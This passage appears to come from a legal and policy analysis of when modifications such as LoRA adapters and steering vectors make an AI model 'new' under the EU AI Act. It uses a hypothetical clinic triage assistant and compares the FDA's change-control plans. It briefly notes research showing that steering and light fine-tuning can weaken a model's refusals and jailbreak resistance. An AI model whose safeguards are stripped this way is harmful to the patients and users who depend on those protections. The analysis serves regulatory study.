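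*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats steering from activations as a change to the system. It lists steering alongside better prompting as a technique that does not directly modify the underlying model, but treats fine-tuning, including LoRA, as a change to the model. The Commission has not adopted the study as its own position, and Sun and colleagues complain that its official guidelines never clearly define a model. The clinics can therefore reasonably argue that their vector changes only the system, but no official ruling supports that argument.

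### The one-third test

Recital 97 allows that someone may modify a model into a new one, without saying how much modification that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only when its work significantly alters how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it carries. As an indication of such a change, the Commission compares training compute, the amount of calculation used in training:

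modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

Sometimes the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. (10²³ is the level above which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose.)

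The test does not apply to the original developer. Anything the developer does to its model after the main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, although the developer must keep the documentation up to date. An adapter large enough to cross the one-third threshold would therefore create a new model if the clinics trained it, but would only update the existing model if the developer did. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the April 2025 draft would have applied the threshold to developers as well. When a deployer fine-tunes a model through a host's interface, the Commission decides case by case which of them modified it, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

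It is unclear whether the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. A July 2026 update by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the known text is dated 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date may be a mistake. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, relies on the 2025 text. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, so a deployer whose modified model is close to counting as a new one should check for a newer version.

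### The test applied to the clinics

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training compute of a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the developer trained the clinics' base model on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was then 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold for a new model is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

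The clinics train their adapter on 10 million tokens of notes. The formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is an upper limit because LoRA training does not calculate updates for the frozen weights. The threshold is 500,000 times higher. To reach it, the clinics would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third as much text as the developer used, or ten billion notes at 500 tokens each.

The steering vector takes even less compute. Its examples come to 40,000 tokens, and the clinics only have to run them through the model once, without the backward calculations that training requires. This takes about 2 × P × D, or 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is about 375 million times below the threshold. For models without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts under the guidelines. Calculating a steering vector doesn't update any parameters, so its official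 figure could be zero.

If the clinics could not estimate the original model's compute, their threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²², which is 63 times lower. The adapter's compute would still be about 8,000 times below that. Because the test is stricter when the original compute is unknown, modifiers have a reason to estimate it, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%.

Crossing the line would also create less work for the clinics than the term "provider of a general-purpose AI model" suggests. Recital 109 of the EU AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification. The clinics would document the adapter and their tests of it, adopt a copyright policy for their notes and publish a summary of the notes used as training data. They would not have to test the assistant against jailbreaks, because adversarial testing is required only for models with systemic risk, and their model falls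 below the 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute above which the Act presumes that risk. A company that crossed the line with a systemic-risk model would take on all the safety duties and have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

### The case for a compute threshold

The Commission bases its case on three claims: duties should apply when a model is changed significantly, the compute used to make a change indicates whether it is significant, and a high threshold spares companies whose changes are minor.

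It is reasonable to tie duties to significant change, because without some such filter every adapter on a public repository might need its own regulatory documentation. The Commission takes this principle from its general guidance on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. But the Commission's list of relevant changes covers only generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Even a perfect measure of all three would miss the loss of jailbreak resistance that Goyal and Daumé found. That loss is hard to describe as a change in generality or capabilities, and the Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for the most advanced models.

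The Commission gives several reasons for treating compute as an indicator of significant change. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and a modifier can usually estimate it without running tests. A modification that uses a lot of compute has probably also used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also considers that its developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

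These are good reasons to think that a modification above the compute threshold is significant, but they do not show that one below it is insignificant. The side effects measured in the previous section suggest that smaller modifications can also be significant. This may be partly because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Weakening safeguards is mostly a matter of removal, so compute may be a fair indicator of new capabilities but a poor indicator of lost refusals. Sun and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning bypassed a model's safety guardrails, and suggest that extensive updates may sometimes change behaviour less.

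The Commission's point about foresight is a partial answer. Saying that a developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should cover them in its own risk assessment. That seems a sensible division of work for open-weight models, since any developer who publishes weights knows that people will try to remove the model's refusals. It also weakens Hacker and Holweg's example, in which an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody has a duty to assess the result. But this answer applies only to models with systemic risk, so the developer of the clinics' base model has no comparable duty to assess what a deployer might do to it.

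The guidelines do not derive the one-third figure. They justify a relative threshold by noting that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed FLOP threshold would be unfair to those who modify larger models. That is correct, but a relative threshold creates a different inequality. When the modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, and the test becomes whether the modifier used a third as many tokens as the developer did. For example, if one 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and another on 15 trillion, fine-tuning both on the same trillion tokens would exceed the threshold for the first but not the second.

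A high threshold does spare companies that make minor changes, and the Commission says that most fine-tuning will stay below it. But the threshold is based on the size of the training run, not the size of the company, so it spares a multinational that steers a model for 50 million users as well as the clinics. This makes only a modest difference to most modifiers, whose duties would cover only the modification anyway. It makes the most difference to those who modify systemic-risk models, because their duties would be heaviest.

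The Commission's strongest defence is that its criterion is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. Modifications large enough to meet it are plausible. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the main run may have used 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. That would be two-thirds of the compute used before it, so the same training by another company would have met the criterion.

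It is uncertain how much flexibility the word "indicative" provides. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions on both sides of the compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but the part on modifiers contains no such clause. The Commission also says in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. Since the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, the clinics can reasonably expect it to leave them alone. A court could still decide that a modification was significant even if it used little compute.

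### Sorting modifications by their risks

Hacker and Holweg wrote in response to the April 2025 draft, but their main objection applies equally to the final text. Some modifications, such as system prompts and filters, use no training compute, and some that use very little have serious effects. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a consequence scan, a structured review of what might go wrong. It is based on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan found major risks, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary.

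They argue by analogy, extending the Act's rule on substantial modification of high-risk systems to general-purpose models. They cite Recital 109 in support and accept that only the Court can settle whether this is right. They then sort common techniques by the result the test would usually give. The table compares their results with the two proposals on where the model ends.

| Modification | Sun and colleagues | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg |
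|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Outside the model | Change to the system | Insubstantial unless it introduces a major risk |
| Output settings such as temperature | Outside the model | Change to the system | Usually insubstantial |
| Steering vector | Not listed | Change to the system | Not listed, but probably substantial if it disables refusals |
| Adapter | Part of the model | Change to the model | Depends on the compute and on the risks in the training data |

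The clinics' adapter could well count as a substantial modification. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then generates a false accusation of misconduct against a real person. They call this a substantial modification regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used, because a scan of the data would have found the risk. Clinic notes about identifiable patients carry a similar risk.

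The vector is harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg consider jailbreaking typically substantial when someone changes or bypasses the weights responsible for refusals. The clinics only want fewer needless refusals, but their vector acts on the same behaviour. However, Hacker and Holweg also discuss an industrial assistant that looks up outdated maintenance manuals, which could lead to workers being hurt or killed. They would not treat its operator as the provider of a new model, because the fault is in the system and ordinary liability law already covers it. If a steering vector also belongs to the system, the clinics could make the same argument. Sun and colleagues make the related criticism that sorting changes into substantial and insubstantial moves the uncertainty elsewhere and leaves open what the model is.

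A consequence scan also depends on people foreseeing a change's effects. It would probably flag a vector meant to reduce refusals in a medical assistant, but probably not Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector, because only a test would reveal its effect on refusals.

The final guidelines also omit a safeguard that Hacker and Holweg had welcomed in the draft. Under the draft, a modifier could become a provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, took the model past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but the second company has used only a sixth of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic critique, warns more generally that the Act's treatment of fine-tuning along the supply chain may create loopholes.

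### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the models themselves. Testers would score the original and the modified model on four broad abilities, including language comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and add up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ(i) − Cₐ(i)|

Here Cₒ(i) is the original model's level on ability i, and Cₐ(i) is the modified model's. If d exceeded some threshold, the modified model could count as new. d is a plain sum so that successive changes in the same direction accumulate, and a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting one large modification into several small ones. In its section on modifiers, the Commission does not say whether to add up the compute of successive modifications.

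Pacchiardi and colleagues' other method compares the two models' answers question by question. The similarity score is 1 when both models always choose the same answer with certainty, and 0 when they agree only as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. This method detects narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because breadth defines a general-purpose model. They set no threshold for either method and regard that as a policy decision.

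The less favoured method would be more useful to the clinics. A vector that weakens refusals might barely change any of the four ability scores, but a comparison on triage questions could detect the change in the model's tendencies. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to later work. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a proposal for reporting shifts in behaviour, includes a sample report in which fine-tuning cuts a model's urgent-care recommendations from 29.0% to 10.8%. A drop of that kind would matter far more to the clinics' patients than a small change in general reasoning.

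Testing takes more work than estimating compute, which only requires multiplying three numbers, and Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that it may be moderately burdensome. They suggest that regulators study the most popular techniques and look for simple measurements that predict how each one changes behaviour. Until someone does that work, compute is a reasonable trigger for the documentation and copyright duties, which depend on how much new data went into the model, but a poor one for safety testing. A better trigger for safety testing would be a before-and-after test of the model's refusals and its performance on the deployer's own task. This would work whether a steering vector counted as part of the model or part of the system.

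The clinics almost certainly do not become the provider of a new model under the current guidelines, so any duty to retest their assistant must come from the rules for systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, warns that a modification or a new use can move a system into a stricter risk class, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is often hard to establish.

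## When a change to a regulated system is substantial

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement. The clinics' triage assistant could qualify as a medical device. Annex III also mentions emergency patient triage, although an assistant that mostly answers questions about symptoms and tablets may fall outside that entry. The discussion below assumes that the assistant is high-risk.

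Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A substantial modification is a later change that makes the check out of date. The definition does not depend on the compute used for the change, although compute matters a great deal for models. EU product liability law also uses the phrase "substantial modification" in deciding who is liable for harm.

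### The definition in Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial when

not foreseen in the first assessment AND (affects compliance OR alters the intended purpose)

A change that was foreseen or planned in the first assessment is therefore never substantial. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the assessment. Defining it broadly requires more testing at the start but leaves more freedom to change the system later. Defining it narrowly saves money but makes customers more likely to make a change that the assessment did not cover.

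Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after release. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the provision, changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The explanatory text in *Recital 128*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A steering vector that staff add by hand does not fit that description, but it can still avoid counting as substantial because the general definition excludes any change planned for in the assessment. Article 43(4) also requires a new assessment after a substantial change even if the deployer only plans to keep using the system itself.

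"Affects compliance" can be read in several ways. On the narrowest reading, a change is substantial only if it makes the system fail a requirement, but then nobody could tell whether a new assessment was necessary without first doing most of it. On the widest reading, any shift in accuracy or robustness is enough, so many ordinary edits to a system prompt would count. Recital 128 refers to a change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. That wording favours judging a change by its possible effect on compliance, before the actual effect is known, though a recital only helps to interpret the article and cannot override it.

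CERRE suggests a middle course, in which a change counts if it significantly affects performance, including accuracy and qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. That seems the most workable reading, provided someone decides what "significantly" means. CERRE would add numerical thresholds where feasible. Under the definition, a change also need not make a system worse to be substantial. CERRE notes that a substantial change could even take a system out of the high-risk class.

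A change of purpose is easier to recognise when a system moves from one use on the Annex III list to another than when its use widens within a single entry. As an example of widening, CERRE describes a system that a vendor assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs, but that a retailer then uses for every job it advertises.

### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The definition comes from ordinary product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, explains when a modified machine or toy counts as a new product. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a test that CERRE says mirrors the structure of the AI Act's. The table compares the three, using CERRE's account of the first two.

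| | Blue Guide | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the change must do | Alter performance, purpose or type, and also change the hazard or raise the risk | Affect compliance with the security requirements, or alter the purpose | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the purpose |
| Role of the first assessment | The first risk assessment did not foresee the change | Draft guidance asks whether the first risk assessment anticipated the new risks | The first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change |
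| Treatment of software updates | May count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance | Draft guidance lists factors and worked examples | Left to future guidance |

The Blue Guide and the AI Act differ mainly on risk. Under the Blue Guide, an unforeseen change is not substantial if it makes a product safer without changing its hazards. The AI Act's definition has no such exception. According to Recital 128, the Act follows the "commonly established notion" in product law, so a court might read the exception into the definition, but the text does not require this.

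Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, whether an update is substantial depends on whether it introduces new ways to attack a product, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. These criteria suit steering well because the last would catch the loss of jailbreak resistance that Goyal and Daumé found, which a test of ordinary performance can miss. CERRE cautions that the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with security, so its method can be used for the AI Act but not its thresholds.

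When a new assessment is needed, the Blue Guide does not require the provider to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification did not affect. This could save a lot of work after a machine is fitted with a new brake, but the saving is less certain for a steering vector, which tends to shift many behaviours besides its target. The provider would have to rerun many of the tests just to show which aspects had not changed.

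### How a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three situations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page. The deployer may (a) put its own name on someone else's high-risk system, (b) make a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or (c) change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

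What this means for the clinics depends on how they got their assistant.

| Origin of the assistant | Provider at the start | After a substantial modification by the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| The clinics built it on a downloaded model | The clinics | The clinics repeat the conformity assessment |
| The clinics licensed a finished triage product | The vendor | The clinics become the provider under point (b) and must assess the modified system |
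| The clinics set up a general-purpose chatbot for triage | The clinics, under point (c) | The clinics repeat the conformity assessment |

In the original example, the clinics downloaded a model and built the system themselves. The Act treats using one's own system as putting it into service, so the clinics were already its provider before any steering. Article 25 would matter to them only if they had bought the system from someone else.

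CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system, sends it job descriptions and CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system, because it gave the system a high-risk purpose.

Point (c) works less well when nobody makes a deliberate decision. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, and staff in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, though they still rank the candidates themselves. If that counts as a change of purpose, many ordinary employers are providers of high-risk systems. An assistant that plans and uses tools on its own might also start doing high-risk work that no operator chose for it.

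### What the original provider owes the new one

When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate. In June 2026 CERRE complained that nobody had determined the scope of this duty. A month later the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 25(2) to specify three things that the original provider must supply where relevant:

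- technical documentation sufficient for assessing compliance with a provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For clinics that steer a licensed triage product, the failure modes may be the most valuable item on the list. If the vendor tells the clinics that its assistant is vulnerable to a certain kind of jailbreak, they can test that weakness first with their steering vector switched on. Access for testing could mean a copy of the vendor's original tests. Without them, the clinics would struggle to measure what their vector had changed. The list doesn't specify who pays or how long the duty lasts, and Article 25(5) protects trade secrets. A breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under Article 99(4).

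The duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer may not want to support a medical product. It fits a finished triage product poorly, because that system was already high-risk and so cannot be changed into a high-risk one.

CERRE asks where such a restriction must appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, as summarised in datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing or examples. The draft addresses what a system's purpose is, not the exception in Article 25(2), but it would be odd to treat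 a disclaimer differently under that exception. A developer that advertised its chatbot with a picture of a nurse's triage desk might therefore be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, even if its terms excluded that use.

Article 25(4) may also limit the exception. It requires a high-risk provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs. CERRE notes that Article 25(4) has no equivalent exception, so a developer that has ruled out high-risk use may still owe help as a supplier. The 2026 amendment lists AI models among the components, and the exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the clinics need a written agreement with the developer of the model they downloaded, even though that developer may not know the clinics exist.

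The Act does not seem to require anyone to tell the original provider about a modification. If the clinics add a vector to a licensed product without realising that the change is substantial, both they and the vendor will still believe that the vendor is the provider, and no one will assess the steered system.

### When the rules apply

These duties do not apply yet. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of product safety law. The general date had been 2 August 2026, but it was postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act. Article 43 is not, but it has no systems to apply to until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect.

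If the assistant qualifies as both a medical device and an Annex III system, the amendment requires the assessment procedure for medical devices but is unclear about which date applies. The clinics would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

The Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to a recital, any significant design change makes a system subject to all the high-risk duties.

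This makes the first change after the date unusually burdensome. Suppose the clinics put their assistant into service in 2026 and it qualifies only under Annex III. They could run it unchanged in 2028 without a conformity assessment. If they then added a steering vector and it counted as a significant design change, they would need a complete first assessment, not an update to an old one. The law uses a different phrase here from "substantial modification", and the usual test is hard to apply because it compares a change with a first assessment, which these systems never had. The clinics would have a strong reason to argue that a vector does not change the design, and a reason to put off improvements that would make the assistant safer.

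### Three hard cases

CERRE tests the definition on invented examples. In one, the personnel department takes the retailer's system for ranking job applicants and uses it to assess existing staff for promotion. It also feeds the system attendance and performance data and adds a function that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, because they give the system a new purpose, new data and new functions that the vendor had not assessed. Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify.

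**Adjusted scoring weights.** The retailer uses the vendor's interface to change the weights that rank applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. No code or training data changes, but different people may now get interviews. CERRE leaves open whether this change is substantial. Under the definition, the answer should depend on whether the vendor assessed the settings that the retailer chose. If the vendor tested cut-offs between 60 and 90 points, a cut-off of 70 would be within the assessment. If the interface also accepted 20, a retailer that chose it might become the provider of a high-risk system.

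It would be fairer to treat every setting a vendor offers as foreseen, so that the vendor had to test it or lock it. The wording does not clearly allow this, because the change must have been foreseen in the assessment itself, and a foreseeable setting may never have been assessed. The same problem would arise if a vendor sold a triage product with an adjustable steering strength.

**A swapped base model.** When a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its system with a newer version and the system's accuracy changes significantly, the vendor remains the provider because it made the change. The only question is whether it must repeat the assessment. Because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, the swap affects compliance and is substantial unless the first assessment planned for it. The exception for systems that keep learning hardly fits, since the system did not adapt itself.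 A vendor cannot assess a model that does not yet exist, but it could specify in advance which tests any replacement must pass. It is unclear whether that is enough for the assessment to have "foreseen" the swap.

**An approved update to one system can disrupt others.** A hospital uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with tighter alarm thresholds for those system A rated high-risk. System D uses system C's output to help allocate beds. System A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, as its change-control plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

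On its own, the update is probably not substantial, because the vendor planned it. But suppose it moves many elderly patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk one. System C will then apply looser thresholds to them and may raise the alarm later than before, although nobody has changed System C. Its vendor tested those thresholds with the old risk scores. The definition compares each system with its own first assessment, so there may be no substantial modification under it even though the patients' care has changed.

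One response would be to treat the four systems as one. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines help decide whether a combination is high-risk, but not who its provider is or whose assessment the update should be compared with. Only the hospital can see all four systems, so it is best placed to check the others after an update to A. But the Act would clearly give the hospital that duty only if it counted as the provider of the combination.

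The European Commission's guidelines on substantial modification might settle some of these questions, but the Commission does not appear to have published them. In June 2026, CERRE described them as forthcoming. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, deal with the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk.

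CERRE wants the missing guidelines to list changes that do and do not count, and to exclude routine updates as a rule. Its series on AI rules has had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a light approach, though CERRE says that its members bear no responsibility for the paper. Because many small updates could add up, CERRE also suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether they have together become substantial, and admits that this would add to the compliance burden. The clinics could easily need such a check, because staff who raise the steering strength a little after each batch of complaints may never make a single change that seems worth reassessing.

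### The clinics' steering vector

The clinics probably did not foresee the vector in their first assessment, because they thought of it only after patients began to complain about refusals. A general statement that staff might "tune" the assistant would be a weak defence, since it would set no limits to test the vector against.

The assistant's purpose probably stays the same, but this depends on how the clinics defined it. If their assessment covered advice on symptoms and common medicines, answering more medication questions only helps the assistant serve that purpose better. If the assessment covered only advice on whether a patient needs to be seen, regular advice about combining ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets could be a new purpose. The clinics should therefore check which topics the assistant now advises on, as well as how often it refuses.

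The effect on compliance is the most serious problem. The European Parliament and Council list poor robustness and vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Goyal and Daumé's results on jailbreaks come from much smaller models than the clinics', so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, they are enough evidence that the vector *may* affect compliance, which is the wording in Recital 128. On that reading, the change is substantial, and the clinics need a new conformity assessment before they use the vector with patients.

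Under a stricter reading that required proof that compliance had changed, the clinics would have to test the vector to learn whether the law required them to test it. An honest deployer would run the tests anyway, but one that preferred not to know could skip them and say that it had no evidence of a substantial modification.

The adapter might also meet the definition because training it on clinic notes brings in new data, and data governance is one of the Act's requirements. CERRE's proposed list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes fine-tuning on different data, revised system prompts that give the system new capabilities, and changes to safeguards. The list does not mention steering vectors, but a steering vector that weakens refusals would fit under changes to safeguards.

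### Choosing a technique to stay under the line

If a new assessment is expensive, deployers have a reason to look for changes that do not trigger one. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", meaning conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. They predict that deployers will adapt a system with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can argue that the modification is not substantial even when the effect is the same.

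They have no observed case of a deployer doing this, which is unsurprising since the rules did not yet apply, so they rely on comparable behaviour elsewhere. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain similar plants that did not legally count as genetically modified. The comparison is apt because that rule depended on the technique, and producers could get much the same result with a different one.

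Under Article 3(23), whether a change is substantial depends partly on how it affects the system's compliance and purpose. The definition mentions neither training nor weights. If a prompt and an adapter weaken an assistant's refusals by the same amount, they affect compliance to the same degree, so a deployer that chose the prompt only for its legal label would gain nothing under this part of the definition.

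A rule that depends on whether a change was foreseen could still favor prompt edits over steering vectors. Almost every deployer edits the system prompt, so a vendor's first assessment is more likely to allow for prompt edits than for vectors. If the assessment gives deployers general permission to rewrite the prompt, a rewrite counts as a planned change even though a vector with exactly the same effect does not. Defining planned changes by their tested results would remove this difference, because a prompt edit would no longer be permitted if it pushed the refusal rate outside the range that the vendor had assessed.

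The lists that CERRE wants could reopen the gap if the Commission organised them by technique. Classing prompt changes as routine would be convenient for engineers, but deployers could then choose prompts to avoid having a change classed as substantial. An entry for changes that keep refusals and accuracy within tested limits would be harder to exploit. CERRE warns that thresholds should not favour one technology over another.

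A test based on effects also needs someone to measure them. The deployer usually decides for itself whether it has made a substantial modification, so Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider independent risk assessments. A deployer can also avoid the question by deciding that its system is not high-risk, which the Act allows for some Annex III uses, such as preparatory tasks. No change to the system can then be a substantial modification until a regulator overrules that decision.

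Choosing a technique for legal reasons is not always harmful. A clinic that tried a better prompt first to avoid a new assessment might end up with a safer assistant, given the side effects of steering that Yang and colleagues measured. The greater worry is a deployer that avoids an adapter because it looks like training, and instead uses a strong steering vector without testing it.

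## Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes together with the device. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it may make, how it will test each one and what results count as a pass. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes later without asking again. The AI Act also exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment but leaves the exemption vague, and the FDA's plan shows how one can work in practice.

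### When a changed device needs a new submission

New devices reach the US market by three main routes. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Many lower-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a system in which the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward.

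A manufacturer that changes a 510(k) device must make a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. As the word "could" suggests, the manufacturer has to decide before it knows the change's actual effect. The rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to keep a record, and mention them in its periodic reports if the device has premarket approval. Both rules also cover improvements, so a company that retrains its software every year to make it more accurate might need a new submission every year.

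The FDA proposed change-control plans in 2019 as a way around this, and Congress put them into law in December 2022. A change that would normally need a new submission does not need one if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for AI software. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title and the same three recommended parts for a plan. According to The FDA Group, which publishes an industry newsletter, the update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must still satisfy the law.

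### The three parts of a plan

**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Retrain on new scans from the same types of machine to raise sensitivity" might qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague to assess. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same change. The FDA will consider automatic changes, and suggests that the manufacturer limit how far they can go.

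**The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- *Data management* covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people training the model.
- *Retraining* covers which parts of the software may change and what prompts a new round of training.
- *Performance evaluation* covers the tests, the statistics and the results that count as a pass.
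- *Update procedures* cover how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

The manufacturer must test the new version against both the original device and the most recent version. If it tested only against the most recent version and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, the device could be ten points worse after five updates without failing a test. Comparing each new version with the original prevents this. The clinics could guard against small, repeated increases in steering strength in the same way.

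The protocol also has to check performance that the change was not meant to affect. In its list of questions for manufacturers, the FDA asks how they will make sure that a gain in sensitivity does not cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. (Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a device detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears.)

**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It also explains how the protocol's tests deal with the risks. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making any of the changes, so it is a forecast that the protocol's tests later check.

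### From plan to release

One of the FDA's invented examples is software for intensive-care units. It analyses patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its plan requires a significant fall in false alarms, while sensitivity must stay within a set margin, z, of the original device's. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test:

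lower confidence limit of (new sensitivity − original sensitivity) > −z

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is 3 points. A retrained version detects 89%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points. It passes because the lower end of the interval is within the margin. Another version detects 90%, but the manufacturer tested it on so few patients that the interval runs from −5 to +5 points. That version fails, although its measured sensitivity is higher. The rule therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to collect enough data.

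In the FDA's example, the manufacturer collects data and retrains the model as the protocol prescribes. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users about the change, records it in its quality system and releases the new version without a new submission.

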